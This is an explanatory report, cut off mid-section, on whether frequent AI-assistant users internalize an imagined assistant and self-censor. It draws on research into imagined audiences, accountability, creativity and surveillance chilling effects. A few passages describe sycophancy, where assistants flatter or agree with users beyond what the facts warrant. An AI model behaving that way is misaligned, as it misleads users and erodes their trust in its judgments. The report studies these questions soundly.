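# How anticipating an AI assistant's approval may lead people to censor their own ideas

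## What the claim says and what would make it true

AI assistants are conversational systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that people use for questions, writing and advice. One conjecture is that people who often consult an assistant may come to carry an imagined version of it in their heads, and may drop or soften ideas they expect it to dislike, even when no assistant is open and none will see the result. This draws on older research into how audiences, surveillance and group pressure shape what people say. Researchers have tested parts of the conjecture, mostly in studies designed for other purposes.

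Suppose a student is drafting a seminar paper by hand. She argues that her town should close its public library and spend the money on buses, and she expects few people to agree. Halfway through her sharpest paragraph, on how few residents borrow books, she thinks, "the chatbot would call this one-sided." She crosses the paragraph out and writes something milder about competing priorities. No chatbot is open, and she doesn't plan to show the draft to one.

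The episode fits the conjecture only if four things are true of her, and each depends on the one before it.

1. **She imagines the assistant as an audience.** An *imagined audience* is the reader or listener a person has in mind while thinking or writing, whether or not anyone will read the result.
2. **She guesses what it approves.** The guess can be wrong. A real assistant might have praised the paragraph.
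3. **She holds the idea back before expressing it.** This is *pre-censoring*: dropping, softening or not pursuing an idea because of an expected reaction.
4. **The habit persists without the assistant.** *Carry-over* is a change in thinking or writing that remains when the assistant is no longer available or expected. An imagined audience whose expected reactions guide a person in this way, though it is absent and will never see the result, is an *internalized audience*.

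The crossed-out paragraph does not settle whether any of this happened. Students censored themselves long before chatbots, and they still worry about their classmates. *Moderate students self-censor the most on campus, survey finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports on 498 undergraduates at Duke University. Those with moderate views held back the most, which left public discussion further to the left than private belief, and right-leaning students often kept quiet for fear of social exclusion. The student with the library paper may have the same fear and be attributing it to the assistant. The conjecture holds in her case only if she would have kept the paragraph had she never used an assistant.

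The paragraph may also really have been one-sided. Psychologists distinguish *informational conformity*, in which a person moves towards other people's judgments because those people seem to know something, from *normative conformity*, in which the person does so to gain their approval. If the student takes the imagined objection as a sign that her evidence is thin, she may end up with a better paper. The conjecture is mainly about what is lost when she still thinks the argument is sound but drops it to escape disapproval. A writer may not be able to tell which of the two reasons moved her.

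### Four habits that look similar

Pre-censoring is most easily confused with taking an assistant's suggestions. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examined people whose AI assistant inserted opinionated suggestions into their text as they wrote. They shifted from recalling ideas to evaluating and elaborating on the AI's suggestions, yet still felt strongly in control. Writers can lose ideas this way because they see another idea first, without fearing or even imagining a reaction. The student had no suggestion to accept, so co-writing experiments bear on her case only if they also check what people write after the tool is removed.

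Delegation differs from pre-censoring because someone who lets the assistant do the thinking may never form an idea to suppress. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a review of the pitfalls of chatbots for individual users, cites research in which frequent users of AI tools showed weaker critical thinking, though this is a correlation and either could cause the other. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. They found extreme cases in which users had Claude script their romantic messages word for word, including the hour to send them, and came straight back for the next instruction. These users were handing over decisions, but the pattern doesn't show that they were suppressing thoughts of their own.

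People also withhold things from machines, and from the internet generally, to protect their privacy. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026), participants considered how characters would respond to AI estimates of the privacy risk in Reddit posts. In 87 of 132 cases, they described moderate self-censorship, such as editing the risky details. In 25, they described stronger self-censorship, which meant not posting, deleting old posts or leaving the site. The milder edits were motivated by a feeling of vulnerability and worry about harm to the characters or people close to them. The stronger reactions had various motives and were the most common response among characters with "privacy fatigue", a weariness with guarding personal information. Someone who doesn't tell a chatbot his diagnosis because the company might store it may not care whether the chatbot thinks well of him. Experiments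 on disclosure therefore need careful interpretation. For example, *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* compares people's willingness to tell sensitive health facts to a chatbot and to a human provider, which differs from willingness to voice an unpopular opinion.

Lastly, users reword prompts because assistants decline some requests. A novelist who wants help with a poisoning scene soon learns to mention the novel first. This is a form of *audience tuning*, adjusting a message to what the speaker thinks the audience believes or likes. The novelist is trying to get something from an assistant she is using at the time, and the rewording doesn't change her idea. Her behavior would be evidence for the conjecture if she began leaving poisonings out of her notebooks.

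Public argument tends not to distinguish between these habits. Bauschard (2026) argues in *Always Already Using AI* that AI increasingly shapes what interests students and how they express themselves, so even work done without it is not really free of its influence. Suggestion and delegation alone could make this true, even if nobody imagined an AI reading their work.

### What an assistant is, and why it seems to have tastes

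*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines advanced assistants as artificial agents with natural language interfaces that plan and carry out sequences of actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. It dates the first of these to the second half of 2023. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa are older and narrower. Conversation matters more than planning for this report, so "assistant" here means a conversational AI system, built on a large language model, that people turn to for questions, writing and advice.

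Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of text, then train it further to make it an assistant. The further training gives the assistant its recognizable manner. As Sharma and colleagues describe it, developers commonly collect human feedback on replies, train a second model (the preference model) to predict what people prefer, and use that model's scores as the reward while they adjust the assistant. Developers now also use other material, including synthetic examples that they generate from written specifications of how the model should behave. The resulting assistant answers millions of people in a fairly consistent way. For example, it may habitually set out several sides of a contested question or attach cautions to certain topics. In this report, its "preferences" are regularities of this sort, which a frequent user can learn to predict, whether or not the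 system wants anything.

Training on human feedback can encourage *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with or praise users more than the facts or the work warrant. A student who had learned from experience with a sycophantic assistant should expect praise for her library paragraph. But this student expects a reprimand, so either the system has behaved differently with her or her view of it is based more on its reputation than on its replies.

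OpenAI counts more than 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, up from 900 million in February, and over 100 million of them pay, according to DoNews's *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (December 2026), a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg. About half of U.S. adults use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). In the same survey, which Pew also charted in *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026), 61% of those aged 18 to 29 had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 19% of those aged 65 or over. These figures show how many people the conjecture could affect, but they include anyone who ever uses a chatbot, while the conjecture concerns people who use one often enough to predict its answers.

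### What evidence there is for each link

It is plausible that people can treat an assistant as an audience. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that most people do not think chatbots are conscious, but that many experience them as "quasi-others", closer to company than to a tool. The paper argues for this but does not measure it. The claim is also about people during a conversation, and whether they keep the quasi-other in mind after closing the window is a separate question.

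Users form theories about what assistants favour. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) drew on Reddit discussions in which people shared ways to spot and reduce ChatGPT's flattery, along with folk explanations of its causes. People who post about chatbots on Reddit are presumably more attentive than most users.

Knowing what an assistant favours gives people a reason to obey only if they treat it, to some degree, as a *normative reference point*, a source they use to judge what is acceptable or good to think and say. Someone who uses it only as an encyclopedia can ignore what they imagine it thinks about library closures. The evidence that people treat assistants as normative reference points is mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that some users asked permission for everyday decisions and others wanted moral verdicts, but users systematically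 handed over moral judgment in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral decisions, participants credited an AI model with superior logic and tried to reason more coolly after dealing with it, but they did not regard it as a definitive moral or rational authority, and some called its decisions tyrannical. Their answers suggest that an assistant can influence how people reason even if they don't defer to it much, and that weak influence might be enough for the conjecture to hold.

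The strongest evidence that people hold back comes from human audiences and from watchers with power. A *chilling effect* occurs when people refrain from lawful speech or inquiry because they expect someone to watch, judge or punish them. *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships* argues that AI agents could spread such effects into homes and workplaces, where people used to be unobserved. It also argues that some people may speak more freely because an agent may give them an audience, "real or pretend", that they would otherwise lack. The best-known result on AI judges is the *AI assessment effect*, in which people present themselves as more analytical when they believe an AI is judging them. Those people are told about the judge and expect it, unlike the student.

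Persistence has the least support, and the closest evidence comes from interviews. For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI for advice on dealing with friends, partners and family. One of them, a teacher, noticed that the assistant usually showed empathy, then gave reasons for understanding you, then made suggestions, and she began talking to people in the same order. Another said of what he had learned, "Now I can handle similar situations on my own." By their own accounts, both kept using what they had learned when the assistant wasn't there. But neither reported dropping an opinion, and many interviewees valued the assistant as a place without judgment. Interviews like these also cannot show what the same people would have done without the tool.

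A randomized experiment can test whether expecting an AI's approval causes people to censor their ideas. Researchers assign people to groups at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance. If a larger difference than chance would produce appears later, researchers can attribute it to the treatment. They often express its size as *d*, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. For example, if students who expect an AI reader keep six contentious points on average, students who expect no AI reader keep seven, and the standard deviation is two points, then *d* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) uses *d* to compare text that people wrote with and without AI. Other studies, including *AI assessment changes human behavior*, report a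 correlation, *r*, instead. For small effects and groups of similar size, *d* is roughly twice *r*.

No experiment has yet tested the whole chain. Searches of preprint servers, the medical database PubMed, news and the wider web in early December 2026 found no study that follows the same people as they imagine an assistant, guess its view, hold an idea back, and later do so again when no assistant is available or expected. Strong evidence for one link would not show that the whole conjecture is true.

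Some of these links can also hold without the others. People might picture the assistant vividly, predict its objections correctly and enjoy defying it. They might write cautiously for an AI grader but return to their usual habits the next day. Or they might keep its manner and none of its supposed opinions, as the teacher seems to have done. If that last pattern were common, it would produce *homogenization*, a fall in the variety of ideas or wording across a group of people, but only in the wording. Many people would open with empathy and then disagree as much as before.

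## How an absent audience comes to guide thought

The teacher who began talking to people in the assistant's order had made an outside habit her own. An American and a Soviet thinker of the early twentieth century each explained how people take on habits from one another in this way, and their explanations lead to different expectations about an assistant.

In lectures that his students published as *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934), the American philosopher George Herbert Mead argued that people learn to see themselves by taking up other people's attitudes towards them. A small child at play takes one role at a time, such as a mother or a policeman. A child in a baseball game has to keep in mind what all the other players expect of her. Mead called the attitude of the whole group the "generalized other". An adult who wonders whether a remark is fair judges it from roughly that position, so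 he can imagine an objection without imagining a particular person making it.

If an assistant came to guide someone's thinking this way, they would find it hard to notice. The student with the library paper would feel that her paragraph was one-sided without thinking of the chatbot, because its usual objections had blended with those of her teachers and classmates. The sociologist Carrigan describes this blending among academics in *Generative AI and the Anxieties of Academic Writing*, where encounters with harsh reviewers and encouraging supervisors turn into "a diffuse sense of what our professional community expects from us". An assistant also resembles a generalized other from the start, since developers adjust it towards what many raters preferred.

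Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist, argued in *Thought and Language* (1934) that children first speak with others, then talk aloud to themselves while they work, and finally talk to themselves silently. He called the silent form inner speech. It is abbreviated because the thinker already knows what it is about. Vygotsky reported that children talked to themselves much less when he put them among children who were deaf or spoke a foreign language. He concluded that a child talking to herself still partly expects someone to understand her.

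On Vygotsky's account, people internalize turns of conversation. Someone whose assistant keeps asking for evidence may start asking himself for it. This fits the teacher's case well and involves no fear of disapproval. A person can ask herself for evidence and still decide in favour of her original idea. The process would therefore produce carry-over without pre-censoring, unless the turns people internalize are mostly reprimands.

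Later researchers studied audiences that people cannot see. For *I Tweet Honestly, I Tweet Passionately* (2011), Alice Marwick and danah boyd asked Twitter users whom they imagined reading their posts. Some named friends or fans, and some said they wrote for themselves. One post could reach a boss, a parent and a stranger together, which Marwick and boyd called "context collapse", and some users kept to topics that were safe with all of them. Eden Litt argued in *Knock, Knock. Who's There?* (2012) that people rely more on imagination when they can see less of their actual audience. A private draft is the extreme case, because it has no readers. The writer may imagine whichever reader comes to mind most easily, and for someone who consulted an assistant an hour ago, that could be the assistant. The Twitter users' caution shows that people imagine audiences and limit what they say to suit them,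 but it is weaker evidence about an audience that will never see the text, because somebody really might have read their posts.

### Private audiences in the laboratory

The psychologist Mark Baldwin studied whether an audience could affect people when it was neither present nor expected. In *Priming Relationship Schemas* (1990), Baldwin, Carrell and Lopez showed psychology graduate students a slide too briefly for them to notice it. The slide was either the scowling face of their department chair or the approving face of someone else. The students then rated their own research ideas, giving lower ratings after the scowl. Because the slides differed in both the person and the expression, it is unclear from this experiment alone whether the chair's standing mattered.

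A second experiment dealt with that problem. Catholics rated themselves after being shown the disapproving face of either the Pope or a stranger. The Pope's face lowered self-ratings, but only among people who practised their religion to some degree, and the stranger's face had no effect. The relatively nonpractising Catholics presumably knew of the Pope, but his disapproval didn't affect how they rated themselves.

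The graduate students' situation is close to the one in the conjecture, because they were judging their own ideas and the judge was absent. However, they gave their ideas lower ratings and didn't have to decide whether to drop any. The effect also came right after the slide, so it isn't evidence of a lasting habit.

The method also has a poor record. It is a form of *priming*, which means exposing people to a cue to see whether it changes what they do next, and several famous priming results have failed when others repeated the experiments. In one, people exposed to words about old age walked more slowly afterwards. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, used automated timing and a larger sample and found no such effect. In a second experiment, they found it only when the experimenters themselves expected slow walking. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1990s*, a register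 of replications, lists two failed attempts at the original study. *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* reports that words about achievement did not make people perform better on word searches, and *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* reports selective publication and samples too small to be reliable. Other priming studies, closer to Baldwin's method, flashed smiling or frowning faces just before another image. According to Replication Index's *Unconscious emotions mindless citations of questionable evidence* (2021), the psychologist Keith Payne could not reproduce a key finding from that research. None of this refutes the 1990 experiments, but they are weak evidence on their own.

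These doubts apply less to an earlier pair of experiments by Baldwin and Holmes (1987), because participants knew whom they were picturing. In the first, 40 women visualized either two acquaintances from campus or two older relatives. When they later rated their enjoyment of a sexually permissive story, their answers tended to be ones the people they had pictured would approve of. In the second, 60 men failed at a task. Among those the experimenters had made self-conscious, men who had pictured someone whose acceptance depended on success judged themselves harshly, while men who had pictured a more accepting person did not. The groups were small, with about 20 women for each audience if the split was even.

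Baldwin explained such results with *relational schemas*, mental summaries of how dealings with a particular person usually go. A schema contains a script for the exchange, a picture of the other person and a picture of oneself with that person. A frequent user of an assistant could come to expect it to qualify her claims, see it as fair and careful, and see herself as the one who exaggerates. If so, picturing the assistant should make her rate a blunt opinion lower, as picturing relatives changed the women's ratings of the story. The result with the Pope suggests that this would happen only to users who care what the assistant thinks of them.

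Baldwin's laboratory also trained people to associate computer tones with images of rejection or acceptance. When the rejection tone played later, women tended to become more self-critical, while men became less so on some measures. If the finding is sound, a neutral cue can bring an audience to mind. A blank document might have this effect on someone who has always drafted with an AI assistant open.

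### How telling changes remembering

What people say to an audience can change what they later believe. Higgins and Rholes (1978) had participants read an essay about a man called Donald and then describe him to a listener who supposedly knew him and either liked or disliked him. Participants described Donald more kindly to a listener who liked him, and their own memories of the essay were later biased in the same direction as their descriptions. Psychologists call this the "saying-is-believing" effect. *Biased retellings of events yield biased memories* similarly found that slanted retellings of a story changed the speakers' own impressions of a character in it.

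The effect seems to depend on producing the message. According to Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), studies from the 1950s had suggested that knowing an expected audience's attitude was enough to change memory. In Higgins and Rholes's experiment, however, they report that the effect disappeared when participants prepared to deliver a message but never did. Todorov's *Communication effects on memory and judgment* likewise found that the listener's attitude influenced speakers' memories through the descriptions they had given.

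This matters for the conjecture because someone who censors an idea in advance never expresses it. If the student had only dropped the paragraph about how few residents borrow books, saying-is-believing would give no reason to expect her opinion to change. But she then wrote a milder paragraph about competing priorities, and she may come to remember the milder view as hers. Similarly, someone who describes a quarrel to an assistant in terms likely to win its sympathy may later remember the quarrel as he told it.

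The speaker also has to trust the listener. In Echterhoff and colleagues' experiments, people's memories shifted toward what they had told the listener when the listener belonged to their own group, but not when he belonged to another. Trust in the listener's judgment of people accounted for the difference. So memories should shift in users who trust an assistant's judgment of people. Most users also answer to friends, employers and others, and Pinelli (2022) notes that very few studies have examined communication with several audiences at once.

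### Making something for a judge

Expecting to be judged can also affect people's work when they don't know what the judge likes. Teresa Amabile (1979) asked 95 women at university to make paper collages. According to Bakadesuyo's *If the best art is done because of passion, not money*, she told some of them that graduate art students would judge the results, and told others that the study was about mood and that nobody was interested in the collages. Artists who then rated the collages found those made for judgment less creative. Amabile (1985) reported that later experiments had found the same effect in verbal work, and that being watched while making art might have a similar effect.

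Her explanation is that people do more original work when the task itself interests them, and that an outside reason for doing it can crowd out that interest. In *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity*, Amabile says this research was influenced in part by a 1971 experiment by Kruglanski and colleagues, in which the promise of a reward lowered both creative output and enjoyment.

Expecting to be evaluated does not reduce everyone's creativity. In *Gender Differences in the Effects of Anticipated Evaluation on Creativity*, Baer (1997) had 66 girls and 62 boys in the eighth grade write poems and stories under conditions that favoured either their own interest or outside incentives. The girls' creativity fell markedly under the outside incentives, but the boys' did not. Amabile's collage experiment included only women, so it could not have shown this difference.

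Going by these studies, people would produce duller work whenever they expect an assistant to judge them, whatever they think its opinions are. Pre-censoring is slightly different because it involves holding back particular ideas. If regular users wrote less inventive stories, that would not show that they had been guessing at an assistant's tastes. The collage makers also expected a real judge, so the result extends to an absent assistant only if imagining a judge has some of the same effect as expecting one.

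### When people know what the listener thinks

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's views to somebody. He argued that its effects depend on whether people know the listener's opinion and whether they have already committed to a position. People who know the opinion tend to move towards it, because this is an easy way to gain approval. People who do not know it try to anticipate objections, which he called preemptive self-criticism. People who have already taken a position mostly look for reasons why they were right.

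Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested all three predictions on 325 people. Participants gave their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some expected no discussion. Others expected to defend their opinions to another participant whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Half wrote down their private thoughts before stating their opinions on a scale, and the other half wrote them down afterwards. Coders scored the thoughts for complexity, meaning how many sides of an issue a person considered and how well the person connected them.

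| Expected listener | Opinion, thoughts written first | Opinion, stated first | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, opinion stated first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

The opinion and complexity scales both run from 1 to 7, and a higher opinion score is more liberal. Among people who wrote their thoughts first, expecting a liberal listener moved opinions by about 0.7 points. The reported test statistic implies a large effect, with a *d* of roughly 0.8. Expecting a listener whose politics were unknown barely changed opinions but raised complexity by half a point. When people stated their opinions first, the listener's politics did not reliably affect those opinions, and people who expected a listener then wrote simpler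 thoughts than people who expected none.

Tetlock and his colleagues found that conformity depended on having time to think, although they had thought it might be nearly automatic. They concluded that people imagined how the listener saw the issue and absorbed some of that view. The private notes fit this explanation. People who expected a liberal listener wrote down an average of 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, against 0.78 among people who expected nobody, although the experimenters had promised all of them that the notes were confidential. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to counting missing ideas, but the paper does not test this difference, and the missing thoughts may never have occurred to anyone.

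An earlier experiment by Tetlock (1983) gave a similar result. As Psych Safety's *Accountability* summarizes it, people shifted their views towards those of a listener whose politics they knew, and thought in more complex ways when they didn't know the listener's politics. The benefits of accountability look less certain outside the laboratory. *Do the Right Thing* ran a simulated meeting with staff from advertising agencies and found that accountability could lead them to emphasize what their key constituencies found acceptable over what was most accurate. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said the helpful kind requires an audience that people respect and whose views they don't know, and no pressure to justify what they have said before.

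An assistant could be either sort of listener. When users cannot tell which answer it would favour, imagining its reply might make them more usefully self-critical. When they think they know, they would probably drift towards that answer. These effects are hard to tell apart if the assistant is known to favour balance, because someone conforming to that preference would mention several sides and connect them, which Tetlock's coders would score as more complex. The student's paragraph about competing priorities might well score higher than the one she crossed out, even if she wrote it only to avoid a reprimand.

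### Whether to picture a reader while drafting

Teachers of writing have debated the same problem from experience. In *Closing My Eyes as I Speak* (1987), Peter Elbow argued that thinking about some audiences gives a writer more to say, while thinking about others makes her defensive or leaves her blank. He advised writers to ignore the second kind while drafting and consider it again when revising. Drawing on Vygotsky's view that speech begins as a social act, he argued that people have to learn to hear their own thoughts, and that weak writers may need more practice at it.

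In *Writing and your imagined audience*, Carrigan describes an audience that inhibited him. He rarely thought about readers until he wrote a handbook chapter on asexuality, presumably for trainee counsellors, sex therapists and psychology students. He began rereading each passage as soon as he had written it and agonizing over word choice, and he wrote more slowly and with less pleasure. He suspected that he imagined these readers as so censorious because he didn't know them. If he is right, a familiar assistant might inhibit people less than a new one, or it might still inhibit them without their noticing.

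The opposing view is that people write badly without a reader in mind. Bartholomae (1986) argued that university students must write as though they already belonged to the academic audience they address, which means imitating its language before they have mastered it. In University of Northwestern's *The poet knows what the copywriter doesn't and vice versa*, a copywriter who teaches technical writing describes taping a sketch of "Dr. Audience" behind his screen while he wrote advertisements for physicians. When he pictures his students reacting to an odd sentence or an obscure fact, he rephrases the sentence or looks for the source.

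Both sides can be right about different stages of the work. The copywriter is checking sentences she has already written, while Elbow is worried about ideas that haven't formed yet. The student crossed out her paragraph halfway through writing it, which is when Elbow would have told her to forget the reader. Tetlock's results count somewhat against Elbow, since people thought more carefully if they expected an unknown listener before they had settled on an opinion. But careful reasoning and originality are different goals, and Amabile's results suggest that expecting a judge can reduce originality.

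Elbow's inviting audience also suggests that anticipating an assistant's approval might make people censor themselves less. Carrigan's *The unexpected words and power that a speaker can find* quotes a passage from Elbow in which eager listeners seem to draw more words out of a speaker. An assistant that is always interested and quick to praise could be such a listener, and someone who kept it in mind might write down more of her ideas.

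### Which conditions an assistant meets

These theories and experiments suggest conditions that make people likely to internalize an outsider as an audience, and assistants easily meet some of them. A schema forms through repeated interaction, and a heavy user may have more exchanges with an assistant in a week than with her thesis adviser in a term. An assistant's manner is also fairly consistent, which makes it easy to learn. But developers replace models, and a sycophantic assistant takes different sides with different users, so its tone may be easier to internalize than its opinions.

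The audience's perceived competence also matters, since trust plays a role in Echterhoff's experiments and respect does in Tetlock's account. AI assistants partly meet this condition. Participants in the study of moral decisions respected an AI's logic more than its moral authority, and people like them might be more likely to imagine it objecting to a weak inference than to an unpopular value.

Most users don't have a lasting relationship with an assistant whose approval matters to them. This is a serious gap, because Baldwin's results suggest that familiarity with an authority isn't enough to produce the effect. The effect should be stronger in the people who do treat assistants as company than in people who use the same system just as often to fix spreadsheets.

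Research on chilling effects deals with watchers who can punish people, which an assistant on a student's laptop usually cannot do. But people may adjust their opinions even without a threat of punishment. Tetlock's participants did so for a stranger who could do nothing worse than disagree with them in a recorded conversation. However, they expected to have that conversation, and they reported feeling more nervous and embarrassed than people who expected none.

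It is less clear whether the audience must seem to have a mind. Chartrand (2008) argued that objects people see as humanlike may influence behaviour automatically, as people do, but this argument relies on the same priming research, including Baldwin's. Clifford Nass and colleagues reported in *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999) that people rated a computer more kindly when the same computer asked for the rating. FORRT lists one attempt to repeat the study, and it failed.

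People can also absorb a standard from something they don't believe has a mind. A writer whose word processor has underlined his long sentences for years may write shorter ones in a handwritten letter without imagining that anyone disapproves. If assistants affect people mainly in this way, their users would be carrying over a rule about how to write, and the conjecture's imagined audience would not be needed to explain the effect.

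## Why people hold back: fear of consequences and pressure to conform

Lawyers usually explain self-censorship as fear of consequences. By that explanation, the student had no reason to cross anything out, because the chatbot she imagined could not fail her, fine her or tell her classmates what she thinks of the library. Social psychologists, however, have shown that people also go along with strangers who have no power over them. The two explanations lead to different predictions about an assistant, but most of the evidence for each comes from studies in which people were watched by other people or were part of a human group.

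The legal explanation grew out of American free speech cases. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court considered an Alabama libel law that made critics of public officials guarantee the truth of every factual claim. Justice William Brennan reasoned that critics would keep quiet even about things that were true, because they might fail to prove them in court or be unable to afford to try. Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, built a general account on this idea. Courts make mistakes, so even someone who knows her speech is lawful risks punishment. If she is rational, she stays silent when that risk outweighs what she would gain by speaking.

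In the simplest version of this account, a person speaks only if *b* > *p* × *L*, where *b* is what speaking is worth to her, *p* is her estimate of the chance of punishment, and *L* is what she would lose if punished. Suppose a blogger has a true story about a mayor and would pay up to $500 to publish it. He thinks there is a 1% chance of wrongly losing a libel case, which would cost him $100,000. His expected loss is $1,000, so he drops the story.

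An assistant can do little to punish a user. It can decline a request or lecture the user, and the company behind it can close an account, but none of this can happen to someone writing a draft by hand. The deterrence account therefore predicts that people will be careful in the chat window, if anywhere, and will relax when they close it. Users who fear that a company stores their chats, or that somebody may read them, have a better reason for caution, but they fear other people, not the assistant.

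People's beliefs about a risk can matter more than the risk itself. *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects* (Levy, 2022) describes American long-haul truck drivers, who have had to install electronic logging devices since 2017. The devices record driving hours, which inspectors can check at the roadside. Many drivers mistakenly believed that the police received a constant stream of data, understandably, because the same devices often did send other data to their employers. Similarly, someone who vaguely supposes that the assistant on her laptop sees whatever she types might hold back, even in a document she never shares with it.

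### Following what others seem to do

Legal scholar Jonathon Penney thinks deterrence explains too little about chilling effects. In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), he cites research showing that people seldom know what the law forbids and often don't weigh the pros and cons before they act. He proposes that chilling effects are a kind of conformity. People who are unsure whether something is allowed, or whether anyone is watching, do what they think others would do in their place. Kaminski and Witnov (2015), in *The Conforming Effect*, had already argued that surveillance pushes people towards group norms without their noticing. Penney later expanded his theory in a book, *Chilling Effects* (2025). In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, he called deterrence theory "largely weakened, not fully discredited", because it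 holds only under specific conditions.

Penney is interested in what chilled people produce as well as what they withhold. Someone avoiding trouble can leave an idea out, but someone following a norm writes what she thinks others would accept, as the student did when she replaced her paragraph with one about competing priorities. Her choice fits conformity slightly better than deterrence, though a frightened person may also write something bland to fill the space.

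On this account, the assistant's inability to punish anyone matters less. A writer conforms only if she is unsure about the subject and takes the assistant's habits as a sign of what people generally find acceptable. A student who had studied library budgets for years would probably keep her paragraph, while one who had never written about public spending might fall back on what a balanced answer usually looks like. She could do this even with no assistant open, because she would still be unsure. But a user who sees the assistant as one company's product, with that company's caution built in, learns nothing from it about what other people accept, so under this theory she has no reason to change her draft.

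Penney's book makes it harder to argue that an assistant could have a chilling effect. Its introduction, *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* (Penney, 2025), lists four things that strengthen a chill: observation, uncertainty, personal threats, and the power and authority of whoever is responsible. Penney distinguishes chilling effects from "garden variety social conformity" by the size of the threats involved, such as persistent police surveillance or harassment campaigns. Chen (2026), in *Book review*, reports Penney's conclusion that personal threats chill people most. An imagined assistant does not threaten or observe anyone, and its only authority is what the user grants it, so the main factor left is uncertainty. By Penney's definition, the student was probably just conforming in the ordinary way. That would be enough for the conjecture, but evidence about government surveillance would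 then be only loosely relevant to her case.

Levy, who admires the theory, raises two problems with it. First, watched people sometimes move away from the norm. She cites the sociologist Sarah Brayne, who found that Americans who had been stopped by police, arrested, convicted or imprisoned were less likely afterwards to deal with banks, hospitals, employers and schools, all of which keep formal records, but did not withdraw from religious or volunteer groups. Some of the truck drivers tampered with their devices, and others left the industry. Second, not everyone can conform, since people who stand out because of their race, a disability or a criminal record may attract suspicion however they behave. If assistants work similarly, some users who expect disapproval will avoid them or defy them, and the conjecture would be wrong about those users.

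Chen reviews the book favourably, criticising only its heavy reliance on American cases. Another problem is that the theory can fit very different results. Penney argues that conformity can lead to silence in one group and more extreme speech in another, depending on the group's norm. This is plausible, but researchers can test it only if they first find out what people believe the norm is. The same applies to assistants. If users became blunter after months with a chatbot, someone could always say that they had thought bluntness was its norm.

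Part of Penney's evidence comes from "watching eyes" experiments, which test whether people behave in more socially approved ways near a picture of eyes, even though they know nobody is watching. Such an effect would support the conjecture, because an imagined assistant isn't watching either. Penney acknowledges that two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found that the pictures did not make people more generous, but other analyses he cites found less antisocial behaviour, such as lying. A person who is about to cheat already knows that others would disapprove, and the eyes may only remind him of it. It's less clear that they would affect a person with an unusual opinion.

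### What people did when they learned about surveillance

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described mass internet surveillance, and researchers could compare what people did online before and after the news.

Penney (2016) analyzed more than 81 million views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, which readers might expect to interest the authorities. He used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of views before and after an event, in this case the June 2013 revelations about NSA surveillance. Views dropped abruptly, by roughly 20 to 30% depending on the comparison, and the longer-term trend also changed. Marthews and Tucker (2017) used 523,340 observations of Google searches in 41 countries to compare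 searches that might get someone into trouble with a government, searches that were personally embarrassing, and neutral ones. Both kinds of sensitive search fell. Fear of prosecution does not easily explain the fall in embarrassing searches, although people may have feared exposure.

These studies recorded what very many people did, which surveys of self-censorship can't do. But everyone could have heard the news, so there was no unexposed group for comparison, and other events may account for some of the change. The Boston Marathon bombing had happened two months before, and interest in terrorism may already have been falling from a peak. Page counts also can't show why a particular reader stayed away. The conjecture is about people dropping ideas of their own, but the studies test only whether people avoid looking something up when they believe a powerful organization might be watching.

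The communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff studied surveillance through experiments, which can separate its effect from that of other events. In one (2016), she reminded some of 255 American internet users that the NSA monitors online activity, then asked all of them whether they would respond to a fictional Facebook post about air strikes on Islamic State. The reminder mainly discouraged people from responding if they thought such surveillance was justified and believed that most others disagreed with them about the air strikes. If the same is true of AI assistants, the users most inclined to hold back would be those who think well of the assistants. In a later experiment (2023), with 540 Americans, she compared a website notice about cookies, which implied tracking, with one about content moderation, which implied censorship. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic,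 Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that both notices provoked negative feelings, but only the tracking notice produced a chilling effect.

Festic and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment so far. They studied responses to "dataveillance", their word for the automated and continuous collection of people's digital traces. For six weeks in 2023, 827 people, representative of internet users in German-speaking Switzerland, received a notification and a short news article on a sensitive subject every three days, 19 times in all. Each time, participants had a 70% chance of getting a version that mentioned data tracking. For example, one control article reported new abortion bans in American states, while the version that mentioned tracking described women deleting period-tracking apps because their data might be used against them. Participants thought the study was about news consumption.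 They said how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the subject online. They could also choose whether to search for information about it or answer a personal question.

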